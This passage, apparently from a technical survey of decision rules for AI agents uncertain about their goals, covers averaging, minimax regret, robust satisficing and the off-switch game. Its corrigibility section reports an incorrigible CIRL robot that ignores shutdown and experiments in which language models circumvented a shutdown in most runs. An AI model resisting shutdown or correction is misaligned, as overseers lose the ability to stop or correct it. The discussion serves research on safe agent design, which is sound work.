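The posterior also depends on how often the agent assumes people make mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step, uses it as evidence about the human's goal, and then decides whether to obey. They compared averaging with a second method, which ignores the prior and picks the goal that makes the orders most probable. If the robot assumes the wrong human error rate, the second method still chooses the same actions, because the mistake only rescales the estimated reward. Averaging may choose differently, because the error rate determines how much the orders count relative to the prior. Averaging does at least as well as any other method when the robot's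 models are perfect, but the second method can be more dependable when the error rate is wrong.

### Comparing value across goals

Averaging needs a common unit across goals because changing the scale of one goal's values can change the choice, as it did for the disk-space agent when the values under H3 tripled. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a form of averaging that weights each theory's verdict by the theory's probability.

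One proposal for a common scale, which Ted Lockhart made in 2000, is to give every theory the same range between its worst and best options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread, when no other comparison is available. If a theory only ranks the options, they use a voting method that gives each option a point for every option it beats. Applied to the disk-space agent, with ties counting as half a point, the three methods give these scores:

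| Method | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Same range for every hypothesis | 0.717 | 0.736 |
| Same variance for every hypothesis | 2.21 | 2.24 |
| Points for options beaten | 2.5 | 2.6 |

C, archiving most files and deleting some, narrowly scores highest under all three, whereas B scored highest in the original units. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the margins are small and depend on the list of options. If the company rules out E, which no version of averaging would have chosen here, the equal-range method gives B 0.667 and C 0.65, and the agent switches back to B. The axioms were attractive partly because they rule out this sort of dependence on irrelevant options.

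In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the view that people should follow the moral theory they find most credible, which avoids the comparison. This view applies the most-likely rule to moral theories, and it too gives weight to only one of them.

Another response is to deny that a common scale exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can rank them against each other. If that is right, a person has no single utility function for an agent to discover, however much data it collects. Even formal work on misaligned goals often has to assume a common scale. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does so in its simplest model, which places human and AI values on one calibrated scale from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best.

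Reward hypotheses about one company are probably easier to compare than moral theories, because managers already weigh disk space against the risk of a failed inspection when they set a budget. An agent could ask what they would pay for a fully cleared disk if only space mattered, and for intact records if only records mattered. The answers might be rough, but they would come from the people whose goal the agent is trying to identify.

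### The optimiser's curse

An agent usually has only noisy estimates of how good its options are. When it picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With ten options the average rises to 1.54, and with a hundred to about 2.5. An agent that searches through more plans therefore tends to overestimate its chosen plan by more, even if its individual estimates are no worse.

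Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose options of a certain kind are worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1. An estimate of 10 whose error has a variance of 3 should shrink to 2.5, while an estimate of 6 whose error has a variance of 1 should shrink only to 3, so the second option is the better choice. An agent that averages over a correct posterior has already made this correction, and on average the policy it chooses is as good as it expected. The curse is an objection to averaging over raw estimates or with a badly chosen prior, and a real system may well be doing one of these.

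Cross and colleagues analyse what happens when optimisation is very strong. In their finite model, people accept an AI's value function if it agrees with theirs on a large enough share of possible states. If people regard no state as perfect and the check tolerates an error about even one state, a function that leads to the worst possible outcome can pass. Their example is a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the crash that happens when both trains turn. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

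This proves that such a function can exist, but not how likely training is to produce it. Averaging would prevent the crash if the agent also gave the correct values more than a 10% probability, because the mean value of the crash would then fall below 0.9. Averaging would not protect against an error that all the hypotheses share. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit optimisation itself, for instance with "quantilizers", agents that choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-rated one.

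### Asking before acting

The off-switch game shows how an averaging agent's uncertainty can affect what it does. A robot has an action in mind whose value to a human is U. The robot does not know U, but the human does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

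incentive = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The incentive is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete some files or ask the user first. The deletion is worth 40 if the files are junk and −200 if somebody needs them. The table gives the average value of acting and of asking, first with a user who always answers correctly and then with one who answers wrongly a tenth of the time.

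| Chance that somebody needs the files | Act at once | Ask a perfect user | Ask a user who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 36 | 30.4 |
| 1% | 37.6 | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 36 |

In the first row, asking a perfect user is worth 20 points more than acting. An agent certain that the deletion was worth 16 points would have the same mean but gain nothing from asking. The spread of the hypotheses matters again because the answer can change what happens. As the chance of harm falls to 1% and then to 0, the gain from asking falls to 2 points and then to 0. With a fallible user, the agent already prefers to act without asking at 1%. Any penalty for asking has the same effect. If an interruption subtracts 5 points, the agent asks even a perfect user only in the first row.

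Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The robot's incentive to wait for the human's decision grows with its uncertainty about whether the action is good or bad, and with how reliably the human's choices track the action's real value. The incentive can also be negative. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the paper's simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

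*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The most-likely rule gives an agent no reason to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a human sends a robot 30 noisy comparisons between options, and the robot uses them to estimate what the human wants. Across 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its most likely estimate never deferred to the human. A robot that used the same central estimate but also measured its uncertainty sometimes deferred. The paper also proves that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

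### When the agent stops deferring

Milli and colleagues show that a robot defers less as it learns. At first it follows most orders because it knows little else about the goal. Later it can recognise some orders as mistakes, and it obeys only the good ones. This benefits the human if the robot's model is right. But in simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out some features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how well its model explains them. If the model explains them poorly, the robot keeps obeying.

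*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a robot can be uncertain about its goal and still leave the true goal out of the possibilities it considers. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so no order will make it choose the alternative. A faulty robot faces a harmful action 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the rest of the game can make up. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

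Deferring to the user can also give worse results when nobody has made a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes not asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.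 If the assistant could tell the user everything it knows, it could always defer without loss, but the paper proves that adding a limited channel of communication can make it defer less often.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two more reasons for doubt. An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are hard to meet when an agent reads thousands of files for a busy user.

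Thorstad defends the basic idea by arguing that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, particularly if people can say how worried they are. An agent that cares about people's preferences should take that evidence seriously. One that ignores an emphatic warning must be either badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it. Thorstad argues that those who expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe need to show why such confusion or indifference would be likely.

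Some experiments with language models support the point about clear requests, although these models do not explicitly average over goals. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from conflicting or unclear instructions. These tasks carried no risk of serious harm, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe.

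A single reversed sign was enough to make Carey's faulty robot confused in just the way that Thorstad thinks needs more argument. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code instead of on the robot's whole model of human goals. With this mechanism in the same game, the human can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if a route avoids the point where the command works, the faulty robot takes it, and the game loses points again.

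## Theory: worst case and minimax regret

Unlike averaging, maximin and minimax regret do not require a probability for each goal. Whichever of the listed goals is the intended one, maximin guarantees a minimum value, while minimax regret limits how far the agent can fall short of the best it could have done for that goal.

### What minimax regret guarantees

If a policy's largest regret is d, no available policy beats it by more than d under any hypothesis in the set. The minimax regret policy is the one with the smallest such bound. In the disk-space case that was C, which archives most old files and deletes some. Its bound was 25.

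Picking a policy at random would not lower the bound. Suppose H1 (free space) had a probability of 37.5% and H3 (keep audit records) had a probability of 62.5%. A, C and D would each average 37.5 points, and B and E less, while an agent that knew the goal would average 62.5. Every policy, and any random choice among them, would therefore fall short by at least 25 points on average, and so by at least 25 under one of the two hypotheses. Statisticians call the probabilities that make this shortfall hardest to avoid a least favourable prior. Here, that prior gives H3 about three times the agent's own estimate of 20%.

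The guarantee also covers blends of the listed goals, because a policy's shortfall under a blend is never larger than its largest shortfall under the goals being blended. If the company cares equally about space and records, for example, with values halfway between H1 and H3, C is worth 45 and the best policy, A, is worth 50. If a goal's values differ from those of a listed hypothesis by at most e for every policy, the guarantee weakens to a shortfall of at most d + 2e. There is no guarantee for a goal unlike any on the list.

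The regret bound limits how much better the agent could have done, but the result may still be terrible if all the available policies are. Regret also counts a missed gain the same as a harm of equal size. D, which compresses the files and deletes nothing, protects the audit records better than C does, but minimax regret rejects it because it frees too little space. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters may not want to give up that protection for more space.

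### Maximin and the least promising hypothesis

Maximin is usually the more cautious rule, but its caution can be misplaced. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, compare two options. The first is worth 0 in a bad state of the world and 20 in a good one, and the second is worth 1 and 10. Maximin chooses the second, giving up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad. Minimax regret chooses the first, because that option's largest shortfall is 1, compared with 10 for the second. If no option could earn more than 1 in the bad state, the good state would never affect maximin's choice, except perhaps to break a tie.

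A reward hypothesis can have the same effect. Suppose the disk-space agent adds the hypothesis that nothing it does matters, so that every policy is worth 0. Each policy's lowest value is then 0, so maximin ranks them all equally. Minimax regret still picks C, because all policies do equally well under the new hypothesis and so have no regret there.

*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) shows that maximin and minimax regret have the same form. Each subtracts a benchmark from every value and picks the option whose lowest result is highest. Maximin's benchmark is zero, and minimax regret's is the best value that any option reaches under the same hypothesis. Minimax regret therefore defines a zero point for each hypothesis, which maximin leaves to convention. Maximin is better if the values share a scale and low values mean real harm, because it then guards against the harm itself.

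### The axioms that separate the rules

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules by their general properties. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum printed in a book in 1954, treats a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. Maximin, minimax regret and averaging with equal probabilities all satisfy some basic conditions. They rank all the options consistently, ignore the order of the rows and columns, and prefer an option that is better in every column. They disagree about three further conditions:

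- Adding a new option should not change the ranking of the existing ones ("row adjunction").
- Adding the same bonus to every option under one hypothesis should not change the ranking ("column linearity").
- Listing the same hypothesis twice should not change the ranking ("column duplication").

| Rule | New option | Bonus | Duplicate hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | satisfies | violates | satisfies |
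| Minimax regret | violates | satisfies | satisfies |
| Averaging with equal probabilities | satisfies | satisfies | violates |

The case for the bonus condition is that the agent receives the bonus whatever it does. Maximin violated this condition when adding 100 to every value under H3 moved its choice from D to C. Averaging with equal probabilities violates the duplication condition. It chooses C when each of the three hypotheses is listed once, but D when H3 is listed three times. An agent with a real posterior avoids this problem because it divides H3's probability among the copies. It no longer treats the columns alike, but it has evidence for treating them differently.

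Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that treating all hypotheses alike and ignoring duplicates conflicts with preferring a policy that is better under one hypothesis and never worse. Suppose policy X is worth 2 under one hypothesis and 1 under another, while policy Y is worth 1 and 2. Without probabilities, an agent should rate them equally. If the second hypothesis is listed twice, X is worth 2, 1, 1 and Y is worth 1, 2, 2, and they are still equal if duplicates don't matter. A third policy, Z, is worth 2, 2, 1. These are Y's values in a different order, so Z is equal to Y and therefore to X. But Z is better than X under one hypothesis and never worse. Maximin and minimax regret rate X and Z equally. Averaging with equal probabilities counts the duplicate as a separate hypothesis, so it rates Z above X.

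Later work often replaces the bonus condition with a version of independence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's policy runs at all. If it doesn't, an administrator follows a fixed procedure worth 0 under H1 and H2 and 100 under H3. The agent must choose before the toss. Minimax regret still picks C, because the coin halves every regret. Maximin switches from D to C, which now guarantees 32.5, while D guarantees 25. If the agent could choose after learning that its policy will run, maximin would pick D again. A maximin agent may therefore want to abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing about the goal.

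Puppe and Schlag consider rules that satisfy the basic conditions, ignore duplicates, and never rate a random mixture of two equally good options below either one. They prove that minimax regret is the only such rule that satisfies independence and ignores new options that are not uniquely best in any column. They also prove that maximin is the only such rule that ignores every new option and satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the fixed procedure is worth the same in every column.

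The proof assumes that the ranges of possible values overlap between columns. If every value in some columns lies below every value in the others, a rule that ignores the low columns satisfies the same axioms as maximin. Separately learned goals have no common unit, so whether their ranges overlap depends on the scale someone chooses. The axioms alone therefore don't require an agent to focus on its least promising hypothesis.

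### How a rejected option can change the choice

Suppose the disk-space agent finds a sixth option, F, which copies every audit record to a protected store and frees no space. F is worth 0 under H1 and H2, and 90 under H3.

| Policy | Largest regret without F | Largest regret with F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 90 |
| C | 25 | 75 |
| D | 50 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 90 |
| F | – | 100 |

The agent rejects F, which has the largest regret, but it now chooses D instead of C. Averaging still picks B, and maximin still picks D. F affects the choice because it raises the best value under H3 from 40 to 90, which increases C's regret there from 25 to 75. If F were worth less than 65 under H3, the agent would still choose C.

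This change is defensible. F would protect the company's records far better than the agent had thought possible, so neglecting them is a bigger missed opportunity. But a new option can also make the agent less careful. Suppose the agent finds G instead of F. G wipes the whole disk, including files that nobody had counted as reclaimable, and is worth 150 under H1 and 0 under the other two hypotheses. The agent rejects G, whose largest regret is 65, but it now chooses A, which deletes all the old files and has a largest regret of 50.

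*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives a similar example. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and doesn't know whether it broke one, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one broke and −10,000 if ten did. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in either case. Checking the box first is worth 5,001 if one broke and −4,999 if ten did. Under minimax regret, the robot checks, with a largest regret of 4,999. If it is also given an option worth 20,000 if one broke and −20,000 if ten did, it rejects that option but now continues without checking, because the largest regret is 10,000 for continuing and 14,999 for checking.

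Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others only if the new option beats them all under some hypothesis. A plainly inferior option therefore doesn't affect the ranking, though it often affects people's choices. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of people chose a pen over six dollars in cash. In another group, which could also choose an uglier pen, 46% chose the original one.

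How much this matters depends on where the options come from. In a Markov decision process with fixed states and actions, the options already include every possible policy, so planning can't add one. But if an agent invents its own options, its choice can depend on how long it searches, and someone could steer it by suggesting an extreme plan, even if the agent rejects that plan. This is a serious weakness for an agent that reads suggestions from strangers or gains new tools during a task.

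Designers could instead fix a benchmark for each hypothesis, for example by asking the company what the best achievable result would be. Adding new options would then not change the ranking of the old ones, but the guarantee would hold only relative to the benchmarks. If the company's benchmark for H3 were 40, C could score 75 points lower than F even though the stated bound on regret was 25.

Losing an option can also change the agent's choice. Suppose F needs a spare backup machine. In the morning, with F available, the agent plans to compress the files that evening, and at noon it releases the machine. If it then recalculates without F, it chooses C and starts deleting files. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that an agent avoids such reversals if it keeps forgone options in the comparison and learns nothing new along the way. If it does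 learn something, it must still keep those options to avoid reversals, and its beliefs must also meet a further condition.

### Far-fetched hypotheses

Because neither rule uses probabilities, one odd hypothesis can decide the outcome. Suppose someone adds a one-in-a-million possibility that the company wants old files destroyed so that inspectors can't find them. Under this hypothesis, A is worth 100, B 80, C 40, and D and E nothing. Adding it makes the agent delete more under either rule. Maximin switches from D to C, and minimax regret switches from C to B, which deletes the audit records.

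A longer list is therefore not necessarily safer, and it also weakens the guarantee. If the set contains a reward function and its exact opposite, every policy's maximum regret is at least half the gap in value between the best and worst policies. The choice of policy still depends on each hypothesis's scale, as it did when the H3 values tripled.

### How hard the policy is to compute

An averaging agent that can't learn more about its goal solves one ordinary planning problem, using the mean reward. Minimax regret can take far more computation. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that a policy's regret in one fully specified problem equals the expected sum of its losses at each step. Regan and Boutilier reject the shortcut of finding the worst case for each step separately and adding up the results, because the worst-case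 reward function can then differ from step to step, as it can in the step-by-step version of maximin.

Finding a minimax-regret policy is manageable when there are only a few possible reward functions. If the transition probabilities are known and the agent may act at random, it can find the best value under each reward function and then solve a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem with fast standard methods. The problem is harder when designers give only a lower and upper limit for each reward. With 100 uncertain rewards, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of extreme values. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, and credit the result to a 2009 paper by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor.

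A policy is nondominated if it is the best one for at least one reward function that the designers consider possible. To find a policy's maximum regret, the agent needs to compare it only with nondominated policies, because at least one of them is optimal under any possible reward function. For each comparison, finding the reward function that most favours the nondominated policy over the one being evaluated is an easy linear problem. The minimax-regret policy is itself a nondominated policy or a random mixture of several.

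Oh and Kim find these policies by treating the possible reward functions as a space divided into regions, with one best policy in each. Their algorithm starts in one region and crosses each boundary into the next until it has visited them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, and in their tests it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method. But Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, find that there are generally too many nondominated policies for the full list to help much, so they keep a partial list and revise it as they learn more about the reward.

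*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. It proves that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard if the policy must always take the same action in a given state. The paper also considers a planner who prepares several policies and picks one after learning which process is real. In every test problem, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero.

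The disk-space case shows the same pattern. If the agent prepares B and D and asks about the audit records before acting, its largest regret falls from 25 to 10. If it prepares A, C and E and gets a full answer about the goal, its largest regret falls to zero. An agent that can ask a question may gain more from preparing a second plan than from finding the best single plan.

### Compromises with averaging

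The simplest way to deal with far-fetched hypotheses is to drop any whose probability is below some limit. The guarantee then holds only if the intended goal is among those that remain. With a limit of 25%, the disk-space agent would drop H3, and minimax regret would choose B with a bound of 10. But there is a 20% chance that the company wants its audit records kept, in which case B would fall 40 points short. A small change in a probability estimate can also move a hypothesis across the limit and change the decision.

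Halpern and Leung use weights instead. The best-supported hypothesis gets a weight of 1, the others get less, and the agent multiplies each regret by the weight of the corresponding hypothesis before finding the largest. With equal weights, this is ordinary minimax regret. If repeated observations single out one hypothesis, the rule approaches ordinary maximisation under that hypothesis. If the disk-space agent sets its weights in proportion to its probabilities, they are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and it chooses B. The one-in-a-million hypothesis would then have almost no influence, but the scale of each goal's values would matter as much as before.

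CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of cases, also limits the influence of unlikely hypotheses. If the agent averages over the worst 20%, a one-in-a-million hypothesis gets a weight of at most 1 in 200,000. The agent can also average the largest regrets, which in the disk-space case leads to C if the fraction is below 40% and to B if it is above. Both versions need probabilities and give up the guarantee that holds under every hypothesis.

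A percentile rule scores each policy by the value it will reach with a given probability, say 80%. Under this rule, the disk-space agent would choose C, which yields at least 65 with that probability, but the agent could ignore H3 completely, however bad the loss there. Regan and Boutilier object that a percentile rule is not fully Bayesian and does not bound the loss. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* finds that some versions can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

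Another compromise is to use a set of probability distributions. Suppose the company's advisers agree only that the probability of H3 is between 10% and 40%, with the rest split five to three between H1 and H2. The agent finds each policy's lowest average value across the set, then picks the policy whose lowest average is highest. The lowest averages are about 47 for B, 49 for C and 42 for D, so it chooses C. If the advisers could rule out probabilities of H3 above 30%, it would choose B. The rule is the same as ordinary averaging when the set contains a single distribution and the same as maximin when it contains every possible one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from a set of axioms in 1989.

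Halpern and Leung describe a regret version, which minimises the largest average regret over the set of distributions and becomes minimax regret when the set contains every distribution. Each version has the same weakness as the rule it comes from. The value version violates independence, and the regret version's ranking of two policies can change depending on which other policies are available.

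Sets of distributions can also make learning difficult. Suppose a passer-by tells the cupcake robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is more likely if one cupcake is broken than if ten are. But if the robot's set contains one distribution for each possibility, and the robot updates them separately, each still assigns probability 1 to its own number, and the robot learns nothing useful. With Halpern and Leung's weights, the weight for ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

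An agent may also be wrong about how people with a given goal behave, such as how often a manager who wants hand delivery leaves a parcel on the porch. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, separates doubt about this model of behaviour from doubt about the prior probabilities. In that analysis, the best decisions are worst-case decisions with an exponentially adjusted loss. The agent handles doubt about the prior by looking for the least favourable one, and doubt about the model by giving disproportionately more weight to large losses. A designer can therefore adjust for each separately.

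In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) connect worst-case averages to AI alignment. They argue that an agent can't expect its list of hypotheses to include a complete and correct description of a world containing other agents as complex as itself. In their model, each hypothesis describes only part of how the world behaves, and the agent prepares for the worst that the description allows. The agent chooses repeatedly and sees the result each time. For one class of linear problems, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Over T rounds, the agent's average shortfall from what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

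## Theory: robust satisficing and info-gap

Under maximin or minimax regret, one extreme hypothesis can determine what the agent does. Robust satisficing gives such a hypothesis less influence. The agent sets a threshold for how much value is good enough, and prefers the policy that stays above it under the most hypotheses or the largest errors. The rule has at least three versions, which can lead to different policies at the same threshold.

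### Three versions of the rule

The disk-space case introduced two of the versions, the counting rule and info-gap robustness. The third comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems such as stock control. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, allow a policy to miss the threshold, but limit the shortfall in proportion to the distance between the truth and the estimate. Their formula concerns costs. For values it becomes:

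threshold − (average value of x under P) ≤ k × distance(P, estimate), for every P

Here P is any set of probabilities for the hypotheses. A policy's fragility is the smallest k that satisfies the formula, which is the largest shortfall per unit of error. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest fragility. A policy whose estimated average misses the threshold has infinite fragility.

Suppose the disk-space agent needs an average of 45 and measures distance by the share of the probability weight that is wrong. If all the weight is wrong, C (archive most files, delete some) averages 15, 30 points short, and D (compress the files, delete nothing) averages 30, 15 points short. Smaller errors produce smaller shortfalls per unit of error, so the fragilities are 30 and 15, and the agent chooses D. Under info-gap, the agent chose C at this threshold because a smaller error is enough to make D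 fall short, even though D never falls short by more than 15 points.

| Threshold | Counting rule | Info-gap | Limited shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | B or C | B | C |
| 45 | B, C or D | C | D |
| 35 | B, C or D | D | D |

The counting rule compares a policy's value under each hypothesis with the threshold. The other two rules, as applied here, compare an average of those values with the threshold.

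Long and colleagues developed their version as an alternative to robust optimisation, in which a planner fixes the largest error to guard against and prepares for the worst case within it. In one of their examples, a planner stocks several locations, and each unit costs 1 if ordered in advance or 2 in an emergency. If the planner guards against every pattern of demand up to some limited total, the planner orders nothing in advance and pays for emergency orders, because stock at one location is useless if all the demand arises at another. If the planner limits the shortfall instead, the planner spreads some stock across the locations.

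In tests on investment portfolios and stock control, Long and colleagues found that their method improved results on new data and reduced the optimiser's curse. Those tests used records of past returns and demand, and an agent that is unsure about a goal may have nothing comparable to learn from. The researchers also mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. To apply it to goals, somebody would have to decide how far "free as much space as possible" is from "keep all audit records".

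### The argument for aiming at good enough

When Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, he was thinking of people who lack the time or mental capacity to find the best option. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that even a decision-maker with unlimited computing power should sometimes satisfice, because the probabilities that maximising requires are not available.

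Their main example is a student choosing a college. The standard method is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance, and add them up. But the scores are guesses, the student's interests may change, and nobody can predict whether a favourite professor will leave. The student could assign probabilities to these possibilities, but would have to make them up. Schwartz and colleagues suggest asking what would count as a satisfactory education, and which college would provide one under the widest range of circumstances. If one college has three field biologists and another has only one, the student can see that the first could lose a professor and still be acceptable, without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

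Ben-Haim applies the same reasoning to foraging animals. Suppose an animal needs 60 units of energy to survive. It expects 100 units if it stays where it is, and 150 from another patch, minus 45 for the journey. Moving has the higher expected net gain, 105 units against 100. But staying is more robust, because the animal would survive a yield up to 40% below the estimate at its present patch, and only up to 30% below at the other.

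The argument is most convincing when the threshold marks a real boundary, as it does for an animal that starves below 60. A company that passes an inspection gains little from passing by a wider margin. Disk space has no such boundary, so an agent that stops at "enough" may give up something the company wanted.

The college example also leaves out the difficulty of comparing different kinds of error. One college may be able to lose two biologists but have little to offer a student who switches to music, while another has the opposite strengths. To say which is more robust, the student must decide whether the loss of two professors is a larger change than a switch to music. Info-gap theory requires a scale for comparing such errors. The student can choose a scale without using probabilities, but that choice can determine which college counts as more robust, just as probabilities would.

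### Does counting bring probabilities back?

Much of the philosophical debate concerns RAND's method, robust decision making (RDM). In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) take its main attraction to be that a robust policy does acceptably well according to most of the reasonable probabilities. A policy that is best according to someone's favourite probabilities may be disastrous according to others that the evidence does not rule out. Cautious rules that use only the least favourable probabilities leave out all the moderate ones.

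The difficulty is in measuring "most". The company's advisers agree only that the probability of H3 (keep audit records) is between 10% and 40%. If the threshold is an average of 50, B passes when the probability is below about 36.5%, which covers about 88% of the range, and C passes when it is below about 37.8%, which covers about 93%. This calculation treats equal parts of the range as equally important. If that means they are equally probable, the probability of H3 is 25%, the midpoint, and the agent could have used 25% from the start. Leonard Savage made this objection to probabilities of probabilities, and Mogensen and Thorstad think it is a serious problem for anyone who adopts robust satisficing on the grounds that no single set of probabilities is justified.

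Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a probability measure needs a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and the advisers' range need not be such a list. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact figure, then neither 20% nor 30% is the correct answer, and the whole range describes what the advisers should believe. The sizes of its parts are then not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also point out that RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct figure exists.

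The reply hardly works when the agent counts states of the world, because exactly one state is the true one. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta acknowledged that their robustness score was equivalent to averaging with equal probabilities, with every acceptable outcome worth 1 and every other outcome worth 0. The counting rule has the same form, so it also depends on how we divide the possibilities. At a threshold of 40, B, C and D each pass under two of the three hypotheses about the disk. If we split H3 into separate hypotheses about tax, safety and payroll records, E passes under three of the five, while B, C and D still pass under two. Without learning anything new, the agent now chooses E and deletes only temporary files.

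Weighting the hypotheses by probability prevents this, and the rule then maximises the probability of a good enough result. That is a reasonable aim, but it is a form of averaging with a pass-or-fail score, and it needs the probabilities that robust satisficing was meant to avoid.

### Is there exactly one intended goal?

Mogensen and Thorstad set aside uncertainty about values, but the RAND researchers also wanted a robust strategy to do reasonably well by different measures of value. Whether the reply works for reward hypotheses depends on whether exactly one of them is the intended goal.

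Sometimes there is clearly a true hypothesis about which goal was intended. A user who asks an agent to delete three named machines usually knows whether substitutes would be acceptable, even if the instruction doesn't mention them. The hypotheses are then like states of the world, and counting them amounts to giving them equal probabilities.

In other cases there may be no single goal to find. The manager who asked for more disk space may never have thought about audit records, and might form a view only when somebody raises the subject. Or the storage team may want space while the legal department wants every record kept, and neither has the authority to speak for the company. The reward hypotheses are then more like interested parties than rival answers to a factual question. Their weights represent how much say each party should have, and the reply to Savage's objection can be used.

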